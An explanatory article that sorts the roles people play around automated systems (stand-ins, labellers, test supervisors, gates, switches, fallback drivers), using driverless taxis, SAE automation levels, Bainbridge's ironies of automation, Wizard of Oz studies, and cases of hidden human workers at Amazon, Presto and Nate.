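# Humans in the loop from prototype to live operation: what people do for automated systems, and how to tell which role applies

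## What people do for an automated system at each stage of its life

"Human in the loop" is a loose term for any person who takes part in operating an automated system. That person may do the system's work, watch it during trials, approve what it produces, or take over when it fails. Companies give people these roles for different reasons at different stages of a product's life. Some of the jobs should end when the software improves, while others last as long as the system runs.

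Before an automated taxi's software can drive, a company can study how passengers behave in a car with no visible driver by hiding a driver in the car. The hidden driver is a stand-in, a person who does the work the software is supposed to do, whether or not the user knows. Meanwhile, other people, called labellers, mark the pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs in recorded street video so that developers can train the software on the marked pictures and score it against them.

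Once the software can steer, the company moves to public roads with a test supervisor behind the wheel, who watches the unproven system and stops or corrects it. In car trials, this person is usually called a "safety driver". Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, reported a couple of dozen such cars in London that October. Wolmar, a long-time sceptic of the technology, had overtaken one that was stuck in a one-lane street while somebody parked.

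The next stage is limited release, with passengers on board. London reached it in 2026, when cars using Wayve's driving software joined the ride-hailing service Uber. *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a person still sat in the driver's seat. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) attributes this to the cars' licences as private hire vehicles, which by law must have a human driver. Britain had opened a separate permit route for driverless taxis in May, but the service did not use it. Passengers can therefore infer little about how well the software drives from the driver's presence.

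Other products go into limited release with a gate, a person who must give approval or input before any of the system's output takes effect. A doctor who must sign every prescription a program drafts is a gate, and so is a dispatcher who must confirm each trip before a taxi can set off.

In full operation the driver's seat is empty, but the taxi company still employs people to support the cars. Overseers in a control room can stop one car or withdraw the whole fleet, but they don't have to step in, and the cars run all day without them. If the software fails or meets conditions outside its limits, somebody may have to drive. The person required to take over in that case is the fallback person.

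### Gates and switches

Job titles and the phrase "human in the loop" are both poor guides to these roles. Computer scientists use the phrase for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use these two examples to argue for sorting people by cause and effect instead, based on what happens if the person does nothing.

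A person is a gate if no output can take effect without their contribution, and a switch if the system produces outputs by default and the person can only prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" more strictly than usual, only for the gate, and call the switch "human on the loop".

The difference is easy to miss on older scales that rank systems by how much authority the machine has. Baum and Laux point to two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. The scale treats this as one more increment, even though a level 6 system would carry out every suggestion if the person fell asleep, while a level 5 system would halt.

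A mandatory sign-off is still a gate even if the person approves everything unread. This is one reason Baum and Laux deny that a gate is automatically an overseer in the legal sense. A person who watches, could intervene and chooses not to is a switch. Their restraint doesn't change that output, but it still has value because they would have corrected a bad one.

A switch can act at three different times:

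- During operation. Someone watches a dashboard and can step in at once. Baum and Laux call this synchronous.
- Afterwards. Someone reads the daily logs or carries out a weekly audit, then adjusts settings or orders retraining. This asynchronous correction changes later decisions and leaves the reviewed ones as they were.
- In advance. Someone sets limits on what the system may do before it runs, and revises them in the light of its behaviour. This is anticipatory correction. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design instead.

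Baum and Laux count correction as synchronous if the reviewer can still change a decision before it takes effect, even after a delay. This includes a company that holds a day's decisions in a queue and releases them only after review. Only synchronous correction can change the outcome of the individual case. A weekly audit of a taxi fleet, for example, comes too late to prevent the past week's collisions, though it may prevent later ones.

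A driver can hold several of these positions towards the same car. In Baum and Laux's example, the car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver objects, so the driver is a switch for routing. In an emergency it brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to correct it, but a driver who can adjust the brake's sensitivity corrects that function in advance. The question of whether there is a human in the loop therefore needs a separate answer for each function.

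The six roles fit the scheme unevenly. A stand-in is an extreme case of a gate, since there is no output without them. Test supervisors and overseers are switches. Most labellers fall outside the scheme because they work before the system runs, and Baum and Laux cover only running systems, but people who correct live records for retraining come close to the asynchronous switch. The fallback person's position in the scheme changes during a trip. The car drives without them until it reaches its limit, and after that the trip cannot continue unless they act.

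### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

The standard vocabulary for these divisions of labour in road vehicles is the levels of driving automation in J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE International. The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation* (SAE International, 2021), replaced one from June 2018. The definitions here come from a technically equivalent text published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021).

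Driving automation has six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (on any road a person could manage). Three of them matter most for telling human roles apart.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over at a failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Fallback person, when the system asks or the car evidently fails |
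| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

From Level 3 upwards, the standard uses the term "automated driving system" for hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task, even if only under set conditions such as a mapped city centre or a motorway traffic jam. At Level 2 the person is still driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the NewlyPossible website, explains that anyone who has to pay attention is a driver, whatever the car is doing with the wheel and pedals.

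At Level 3, the fallback person does not have to monitor the system but must be receptive to a request from the car or an obvious breakdown such as a burst tyre. The superseded 2018 edition of SAE International's *J3016* explains the difference with a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they were not monitoring it. After a request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds, and then the person either drives on or brings the car to a safe stop.

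Level 4 removes that duty because the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help when it fails or leaves its permitted conditions. The 2021 text defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car may stop in its own lane, pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or drive itself back to a depot. A Level 3 car may be able to make such a stop on some roads, but that does not make it Level 4.

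The levels describe what the manufacturer designed, and a person's conduct does not alter them. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the designated fallback, despite being unfit for the role. Under the 2018 edition, a system designed for Level 4 likewise remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it during trials. So an observer cannot infer the level from seeing a person behind the wheel, or infer from the level what that person is doing there. Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can gain commercially by blurring the line between supervised and driverless systems, and that drivers who believe their system is closer to driverless than it is stop giving it the attention that Level 2 depends on.

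### Releasing people in steps

The taxi's progress from hidden driver to empty seat suggests that human involvement is a phase, and many engineers see it that way. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields that included telecoms, defence, banking, aviation and cars. All worked on software that contains generative AI or is written with its help. Normally, a person reviewed the AI's output before it led to any action. Many expected to move next to looser supervision, in which people watch and intervene only in exceptional cases.

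A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies gave the clearest account. He said humans need to be in the loop "at the start", and as confidence grows "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". His customers pictured an operator who presses a button and waits for the vehicle to return from its mission. He divided that operation into about 250 parts, each of which needed serious work. He also described engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a test tank or similar controlled setting, the five-million-dollar machine went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off had to end the run.

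These interviews are evidence of what people expect, but much weaker evidence that release in steps works. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional networks, and did not aim for a representative sample. They quote only the underwater-vehicle consultant on release in steps and report that three others foresaw a similar path. Few organisations had yet reached the stage where people intervene only in exceptional cases, and no interviewee described the next stage, where people only set aims and limits, as being in operation.

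Some of the organisations would still need a person however much they trusted the software, because rules required one, as with the London taxi licence. One bank's own policy required a person in the loop of every AI system. A defence architect said that people stayed in place whatever the technology could do because national law holds humans responsible for lethal decisions, and that the law would change quickly in a war.

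### Ironies of automation

The older objection to releasing a system in steps is that the middle steps may be the worst. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial process plants and aircraft flight decks. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator, but they leave behind an arbitrary collection of tasks that they "cannot think how to automate". The main ones are usually watching that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

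Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's setting in a few actions and bring the process smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots, and the process swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Takeover is also a bad time to be out of practice, because something has probably gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build one up, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

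Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, published by Mackworth in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

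Operators also fail to monitor a system effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time, Bainbridge wrote. This loss of attention is usually called automation complacency. It grows as operators see the system succeed, whereas the half-hour limit would affect someone watching a dull screen on their first day.

The two views lead to different readings of the intervention rate, which is how often a person corrects, overrides or helps the system per mile, task or decision. A company that releases people in steps will see a falling rate as a reason to relax supervision. On Bainbridge's account, a falling rate also means that the remaining supervisor gets less practice, has less reason to look, and faces rarer and stranger failures. Both readings can be correct. Baum and Laux accept that Bainbridge's point applies to their own scheme, since turning a gate into a switch changes the mental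 demands on the person and may make effective oversight harder.

Bainbridge recommended that systems shut themselves down where doing so is simple and cheap. A Level 4 car does much the same when it reaches a minimal risk condition. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that a plant without one should not be built if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. For slower failures, Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control, simulator practice, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control.

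Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Most of the operators it discusses were skilled before automation arrived, but Bainbridge worried about their successors, who would never have run the plant by hand. Some people Bosch and colleagues interviewed described a similar worry about AI in 2026. At the bank, employees who handed their core thinking to AI were losing the ability to judge its output. At a financial analytics firm, senior engineers became more productive with the tools, while juniors became less effective because they lacked the understanding to check generated code. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that to prevent such skill gaps, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training one.

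## A person acting as the computer: the Wizard of Oz studies

In a Wizard of Oz study, a participant uses what looks like a working system while somebody out of sight, the wizard, produces some or all of its responses. For example, the participant might ride in a taxi that seems to drive itself but has a concealed driver. Designers can then watch people use a product that nobody can build yet, or that would cost too much to build before anyone knows whether it is worth having. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) defines the method to include studies whether or not the participant knows about the wizard.

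Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), trace the method of having a person act as the computer to a 1971 test of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. According to Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, researchers at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory had the same idea in 1975 and called it the "experimenter in the loop technique". J. F. Kelley, a doctoral student there, coined the name now used, "Wizard of Oz". Green and Wei-Haas believe it came from a seminar where somebody asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter. Kelley replied that the same thing happened to Dorothy, who discovers in the children's story that the great wizard is an ordinary man working controls. In a 2018 essay, *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley adds that the laboratory had an actual curtain.

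### The listening typewriter

In 1980 a top speech recogniser cost $70,000 and could handle five words spoken together, from a vocabulary of 120. In *A Simulated Listening Typewriter*, Schmandt recalls using one to build some of the first conversational speech interfaces. IBM's Watson research centre was then working on a machine that would type whatever a person dictated. John Gould, who worked there, wanted to know whether people would find an imperfect version useful. *Composing Letters with a Simulated Listening Typewriter* (Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz, 1983) tested this without a recogniser.

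Participants dictated letters, such as job applications, into a microphone in front of a screen. A skilled typist in another room typed what they said, and a program imitated a limited machine by showing a placeholder for any word outside its vocabulary, which was set to 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited size. Some versions accepted continuous speech, while others required a pause after every word. The experimenters enforced the pauses by muting the participant's sound for a few seconds whenever the typist began a word. Saying "nuts" erased the last word, and "nuts 5" erased the last five.

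Gould and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, people with no experience of dictation took part for two days each and also wrote letters by hand for comparison. In the second, IBM executives who dictated routinely took part for a day and also composed letters with ordinary dictation equipment and with a secretary who took shorthand. The researchers measured how long each letter took and which method people preferred. English teachers ranked the letters by how likely a reader was to grant the request.

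Gould and colleagues concluded that some versions of the simulated machine could be at least as good as handwriting and dictation, even on first use. Schmandt summarises the detailed results, which are less favourable. Newcomers' composition times varied much more between people than between versions. The executives liked seeing their words appear but consistently found the machine slower than their usual dictation. As expected, participants preferred larger vocabularies and continuous speech. The newcomers found a small vocabulary more frustrating than pausing between words, while the executives disliked the pauses at every vocabulary size.

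IBM's engineers could draw conclusions from this years before they had a product. Vocabulary size mattered a great deal, and a machine that needed speakers to pause between words might still be useful if it recognized enough words. The engineers would also have to design dictation and correction together, since people did both at once.

A later study at the University of Dundee, *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (Murray, Arnott and colleagues, 1990), had less encouraging results. It repeated part of Gould's work with an operator who used machine shorthand and could keep up with natural speech, but the faster operator did not make people compose faster. In one experiment, 22 students averaged 10.9 words per minute by voice and 17.9 by hand. Their handwriting was also substantially faster than the voice composition in Gould's study. Murray and colleagues used students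 and document summaries where Gould used office workers and letters, so the results do not directly contradict Gould's. But they suggest that the slow part was deciding what to say and correcting it, which a better recogniser would not fix.

### Kelley's calendar program

Gould used a wizard to evaluate an idea. Kelley used one to build a program, and planned from the start to remove the wizard. The program was CAL, short for Calendar Access Language, which let business people with little computer experience manage their appointments by typing ordinary English. Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications*, describes six steps:

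1. Kelley interviewed 23 professionals about their calendars. A programmer might easily require an end time for every appointment, but some of them flatly refused to think about end times in advance.
2. He wrote the functions that store and change appointments in a database.
3. He simulated everything else. There was no language software yet, so he read each message and answered as the program. The paper does not give the number of participants.
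4. He used the recorded messages to write a first version of the language software, which looked for known words and phrases and did not analyse grammar.
5. Fifteen people used this version while Kelley watched from another room, on a terminal that copied their keystrokes, and stepped in when the program made a mistake. After each session he extended the software. He also had a program that re-ran difficult messages from earlier sessions, to check that the changes had not broken anything.
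6. Six more people used the final program. Kelley did not intervene or change the software between sessions.

Between steps 3 and 5, Kelley therefore went from being a stand-in to being what Baum and Laux call a switch.

Step 5 could end only if new participants stopped bringing many new ways of saying things. The first participant used 55 different words, all of which Kelley had to add to the dictionary. The second used 40, of which 22 were new. After ten one-hour sessions the dictionary had almost stopped growing, and on average each participant used about two words that nobody else did.

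Kelley withdrew when he judged that further sessions would add little and the program needed very few interventions. He made this judgement during the study and did not use an exit criterion, which is a result fixed in advance at which a human role is reduced or removed. Step 6 makes up for much of that weakness. A low intervention rate while the wizard is present shows only that he saw little reason to step in, whereas the last six sessions showed how the program performed without his help.

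Those six people stored 87 appointments. Kelley reports CAL's success at this under four definitions of an error, each of which adds to the one before:

| What counts as an error | Errors so far | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAL stored a wrong appointment | 3 | 97% |
| Also: CAL stored a wrong appointment, but the user noticed and fixed it | 5 | 94% |
| Also: CAL failed to understand a time and gave up | 7 | 92% |
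| Also: CAL was confused, but asked the user and got it right | 12 | 86% |

All three errors in the first row came from one participant, who typed times without a colon, as in "630". With only six people, one person's habit can move the result by several points. The sessions also lasted about an hour, so they are little guide to how well CAL would have worked over months of daily use. Kelley did not expect CAL's language rules to work outside calendars, though he thought other developers could reuse the method.

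Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984) applied the same procedure to an electronic mail program. They tested people in a laboratory and in a shop in a shopping centre, where an unseen operator translated commands the program did not recognise. They planned to reduce the operator's share of the work by adding people's own commands to the software.

### What a simulation can and cannot show

A Wizard of Oz study is a good way to collect the language people use. Transcripts of people talking to each other may be a poor substitute because, as Kelley suggested, people may use fewer unusual words when they think they are talking to a machine. The method also shows how people organise their work. In the last Dundee experiment, most participants dictated a whole document before correcting it. They spent about 17 minutes correcting and 5 dictating, so the designers had more to gain from a better editor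 than from faster transcription.

Evidence about demand is weaker, because people can only compare the imaginary product with what they know. Gould's participants compared it with handwriting and dictation. The experiments did not have people type their own letters, which Schmandt presumes was because few could type. By the time good dictation software reached consumers, managers were typing their own memos, a change that even a perfect simulation in 1983 would not have revealed. Schmandt thinks this change was part of the reason the software had only modest success.

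The method cannot show whether software can do the task. Gould's typist could understand continuous speech, which IBM's engineers had not yet got a computer to do. Kelley had to build CAL and run it without human help to find out whether it could interpret its users' input.

A wizard also makes different mistakes from a machine. Gould's program marked each word it did not recognise, so participants could see where it had failed. Schmandt points out that a real recogniser is just as likely to substitute a wrong word, which is harder to notice. The errors in Gould's study were therefore easier to spot than a real machine's would have been, and participants' patience with them may not carry over to real recognisers.

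Response speed can also mislead, because the simulation may be slower or faster than the real system. CAL responded more slowly in step 5 than in the final test because Kelley needed time to intervene, and many participants complained about the wait. Fast interaction may be impossible to simulate. Pettersson and Wik, whose university built a tool for such studies, ruled out action games from the beginning because no wizard could keep up with the player.

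### Keeping the wizard consistent

A tired or hurried person may not respond to the same input the same way twice, as a program usually will. Green and Wei-Haas saw the practical problems when ten teams totaling 38 University of Michigan students designed a home banking program. Most teams used wizards, who stored standard messages on function keys so that one keystroke could send a whole menu. Wizards forgot to press the return key, and if the wizard and the participant typed at the same moment, their letters mixed on both screens.

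Several teams did better with two wizards, one of whom helped look up the right response. Practice runs before the first participant also shortened the delays. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) describes Wizundry, a later software platform that lets several wizards divide up a speech task in real time. Horizon CDT's *Performing the Wizards of Oz* (2020) argues that a valid study depends on meticulous care and on collaboration among the researchers throughout.

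A strict script is the most reliable way to keep a wizard consistent, but a wizard who can only choose from prepared answers can't help when a participant does something unexpected. Pettersson and Wik see the wizard's ability to notice a problem and improvise as a main strength of the method early in a design. They accept an incomplete script in the first round and fill it in as they learn. A researcher comparing two designs needs a strict script, because otherwise the difference in results may come from the wizard.

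### Deceiving the participant

Kelley told participants that he would be in the next room watching the printout, but not that he might be writing the replies. Nobody seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone, even though the supposed computer output contained spelling mistakes.

The usual defence of the deception is that it is mild, that it makes people behave more naturally, and that the researcher reveals the truth afterwards. In a 2018 essay, Kelley hoped that researchers always do so in the debriefing. A debriefing soon after the session limits how long anybody is misled, whereas companies that sold hidden human labour as automation had no planned point at which to reveal the truth.

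Telling people afterwards does not resolve the privacy problem, because they may already have told the machine things they would not tell a stranger. Kelley's participants typed in their own appointments, and his interviews had shown that some people guard their calendars closely. His warning about the printout partly addressed this. A researcher can go further by telling participants beforehand that staff will read everything they type, or by giving them invented material to type.

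Murray and colleagues tested whether the deception was necessary. In their first experiment, they told half the participants about the hidden operator and let the others believe the machine was real. The informed participants rated the system higher and were more impressed by it. They may have been judging the idea and forgiving the crude simulation, though the experiment cannot confirm that. The study still worked with informed participants, but their ratings differed, so results from informed and deceived participants are not interchangeable. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (1990), a journal article on the same work, treats participants' awareness of the simulation as an important variable.

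### Wizards after language models

Researchers used the method heavily for speech because speech recognition was hard. *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018) reviewed 68 papers and found that about a third of the systems in them (26) were simulations with a wizard. Language models have since removed much of that difficulty, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use human wizards, often for other reasons.

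One reason to use a hidden person in place of an AI is to control what participants hear. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) studied how an AI's opinion affects people's moral decisions. Researchers told participants that an autonomous AI was doing the same task, but a hidden assistant was playing recorded messages in a robotic voice, in a fixed order. Some messages gave only a decision, and others added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. A language model could have produced such answers live, but it might have given each participant a different argument. The recordings kept the arguments consistent, though the experiment depended on deceiving participants.

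Other researchers want the wizard to improvise. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), a wizard joined a designer's video call as "Agent" with the camera off, watched the designer's screen, and typed replies that software read aloud. The wizard had general guidelines but no full script, because the researchers were still exploring what such an agent should do. In *PAPEL* (2026), a wizard played an AI assistant for five pairs of parents and children practising English with a toy kitchen. The parents often copied the assistant's phrases when they spoke to their children, which matters to designers because the assistant's wording becomes part of the lesson. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) applies the method to emotions in customer service conversations.

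A language model can also take the wizard's place. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* cites research that calls such models "Scarecrows", quick and capable stand-ins that require caution and openness about their use. *SRWToolkit* (2025), a paper on an open-source toolkit for studies with robot avatars, cites a 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues on how language models behave as wizards. There is still little evidence on how results from model wizards compare with those from human wizards. A model does not get tired and can answer many participants at once, but its errors and delays may differ from the planned product's as much as a human's do. If the product will run on the same model, the study is closer to an ordinary prototype test.

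Researchers preparing *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) considered doing the reverse and presenting a language model as a human. In a trial with 28 people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, one had accepted its long answers as unchangeable and never asked for shorter ones. The researchers hoped people would talk more naturally if they thought they were talking to a human, but dropped the plan because it would have taken extra effort, including slowing the model's replies to human typing speed.

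## Hidden workers behind products sold as automatic

Some companies have sold products that worked much like a Wizard of Oz study without telling their customers or investors. The hidden workers are mostly contractors, often in low-wage countries.

Sociologists have studied this labour from the workers' side. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, asked what small paid online tasks contribute to AI systems. They drew on an inventory of task platforms, three interviews with clients and platform owners, and a survey in which 908 workers on a French platform described their latest task. They found three functions:

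- AI preparation: workers produce and annotate data for training. This is the labeller's job.
- AI verification: workers check outputs after release, such as whether search results match what the user asked for.
- AI impersonation: workers do all or part of what an unreliable algorithm is supposed to do. They are stand-ins.

Impersonation is hard to count because companies often conceal it, as Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) note in *Where does AI come from?*. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of the instructions platforms give data workers, found only one example. A large social media company had people chat with its users from a prepared set of facts and change the subject when they did not know an answer. But a search of task platforms may miss most of this work. Tubaro and colleagues expected companies to use more stable suppliers that operate like firms for impersonation,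 because it requires higher-quality work. Two of the three products below relied on such teams.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

In a shop with Just Walk Out, customers identify themselves at the entrance, take what they want and leave. Software uses cameras and weight sensors to work out who took what, and Amazon charges each customer and sends a receipt.

In April 2024, Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out, its cashier-free checkout system, from its US grocery shops. A May 2023 story about the system, *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled* (The Information), then spread online. A follow-up by its reporter, *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (The Information, 2024), repeated the main finding that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling video for training and double-checking some purchases. *Amazon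 Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a summary of the original reporting, says people carried out about 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. This figure caused the most argument.

Amazon (2024) denied that workers in India were watching shoppers live and adding up their bills, as many readers had concluded. It said that staff labelled data, and that the software generated receipts automatically, without staff watching live video. In an interview, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar said that people also reviewed "a very small percentage" of videos as part of the receipt process, and that somebody might verify a result when the software's confidence in it fell below a threshold. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high, but agreed that staff had labelled a significant portion of early visits to the large shops. He said they did this after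 the visits, to train the software.

Amazon's denial and Kumar's account can both be true, because a worker can check a recorded clip before a receipt goes out without ever watching live video. Both sides agree that people in India looked at many recordings, but they disagree about what role those people had. A worker who tagged a visit after the customer had received the receipt was a labeller. A worker whose check delayed the receipt was a gate, at least for that sale. A worker who compiled the list of goods from the video because the software had no usable answer was a stand-in.

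A log of individual sales would settle the matter if it showed when Amazon issued each receipt, when a person finished reviewing the visit, and whether that person started from the software's list or a blank one. Kumar declined to give even the percentage of receipts that people reviewed. The figure of 700 doesn't provide that percentage, because it counts reviews, and one long grocery trip might have needed several. It may also combine training work with receipt checks, as Kumar suggested. The reported target suggests that Amazon never planned to remove people entirely. If no sale needed more than one review, meeting the target would have left people checking 2% to 5% of purchases.

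### Presto Voice

Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant technology company, sold Presto Voice, which took orders at drive-through restaurants. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc.* (2025) describes what the product's hidden workers did. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, published this order in January 2025, and Presto accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

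At first, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, and Presto did not adequately disclose this. In September 2022 Presto began installing its own system at other clients' restaurants. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a human agent, usually in the Philippines or India. The agent entered the order, and software read a confirmation back to the customer. The system could not process any order without the agent. In June 2023 Presto began piloting a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but agents still had to enter about 70% of orders.

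Meanwhile, Presto told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Presto counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in, so an order that an agent in the Philippines had typed still counted as automatic. The choice of whom to count changes the result for Presto's own system completely:

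| What the figure measures | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| No help from restaurant staff, as reported in January 2023 | Over 95% |
| No help from restaurant staff, average disclosed in December 2023 | 85% |
| No order entry by an off-site agent, pilot version | About 30% |
| No order entry by an off-site agent, original version | 0% |

Some executives saw the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that Presto was quoting its 95% figure to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, because software transcribed the speech. The agents were stand-ins only for entering the order, but that was the function Presto said it had automated.

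Presto disclosed its use of human agents in October 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed an agent. In December it said this figure applied only to the few pilot sites, and that agents handled every order at most of the others. A financial analyst who followed the company reported having thought until November that "non-intervention" meant no human was involved at all.

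The SEC found that Presto had misled investors, under a provision that requires only negligence, and ordered it to commit no further violations. The SEC imposed no fine, and it considered the company's poor finances and cooperation when it accepted the settlement. That month, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had already bought the business and would continue it as a private company.

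### Nate

The allegations about the shopping app Nate are more serious because they include criminal fraud. Nate promised to buy an item from any online shop with a single tap. The app was supposed to choose the size, fill in the payment and delivery details and confirm the purchase. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC sued him the same month.

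The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to intervene. He replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the app's target customers and main shops. The SEC says contract workers were then completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising about $34 million more, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Prosecutors say hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines did the work.

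Saniger's answer, as the SEC quotes it, excluded failures such as rejected cards and sold-out goods, and assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world". Nate had no such user base, so the figure can't have been a plain count of real orders. Nate kept such a count on an internal dashboard, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees the numbers were a trade secret.

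The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete test purchases by hand, and that he gave them a list of potential investors whose later orders they should handle just as promptly. If this is true, the demonstrations resembled a Wizard of Oz study, except that nobody told the investors afterward that people had done the work, and some of them went on to invest millions of dollars.

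In autumn 2021 Nate began to use "bots", simpler programs that could buy only from websites they had been trained on. After a news article questioned the company's technology in June 2022, Saniger allegedly said that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". According to the government, people had handled nearly all orders until Nate introduced the bots. Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

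Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test* (2026), describes this as the first case over AI claims to proceed towards trial instead of settling. When the firm wrote in June 2026, both cases were at an early stage and no trial had tested the allegations. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November.

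### Why the last cases stay with people

A company may plan to use human stand-ins for a few months and still need them years later, even if it is honest about them. Suppose it handles a million orders a year and pays workers 50 cents for each order they complete. Software that takes over the easiest 70% of orders saves $350,000 a year. A later improvement that cuts the human share from 5% to 4% saves only $5,000 a year. It may also cost more to build, because the remaining orders are unusual in different ways and the company has few examples of each. If the company considers only costs, it will stop automating when the next improvement costs more than the wages it would save.

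That point comes sooner when wages are low. Tubaro and colleagues found that many French technology companies look for data workers in poorer French-speaking countries such as Madagascar, where each hour of labour that software replaces saves less money. Staffing costs also fall more slowly than the share of orders that people handle. A drive-through customer will not wait long, so agents must be on shift throughout opening hours even if they rarely have to step in. And if a business grows from 1,000 orders a day to 10,000 while the share handled by people falls from 20% to 5%, the number they handle still rises from 200 a day to 500.

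The remaining cases also keep changing. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that Just Walk Out would need significant retraining for new layouts and product ranges in the company's grocery shops. Nate, in its pitch to investors, dismissed bots because they crashed whenever a shop added a product or permanently changed its design. Software may therefore need people again when the shops it has learned change.

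Accuracy gives companies another reason to keep people. A Presto executive wrote in January 2022 that the system could reach 95% accuracy or more with humans, and that the company would move to its own technology only when it had "nailed" the human part. This was a condition for launching the product with human agents, and the SEC's findings include no equivalent condition for removing them.

Researchers call the wider pattern the paradox of automation's "last mile". In a piece with that title, the Social Media Collective (2015) argued that automation depended on people available online to answer requests for help, and that this would last for a long time even if machines could eventually do most work. Mary Gray, who helped develop the idea, told the Council on Foreign Relations that every technological development creates new needs for human insight.

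Tubaro, Casilli and Coville likewise conclude that this labour is a structural part of AI production and will not disappear as the technology matures. Their evidence that it will last is limited, because they expected this from the start and did not formally test it, and because they did their fieldwork in 2017 and 2018, before large language models could do many of these tasks. Their conclusion also concerns demand for workers across the whole industry. A single product can stop needing stand-ins while the same contractors move on to the next one, so lasting demand across the industry is no excuse for permanently keeping people behind a product that its maker calls automatic.

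### When early human labour is defensible

Amazon argued that human reviewers are common in any AI system that values accuracy, which is plainly right for labelling. People who stand in for the system can also help train it. When a Presto agent read a transcript and entered the order, the transcript could serve as a training input and the order as its correct output. Serving the first customers by hand also shows a company which requests are common before it pays engineers to automate them. Kelley used a hidden person in this way in his calendar study, and planned from the start to withdraw.

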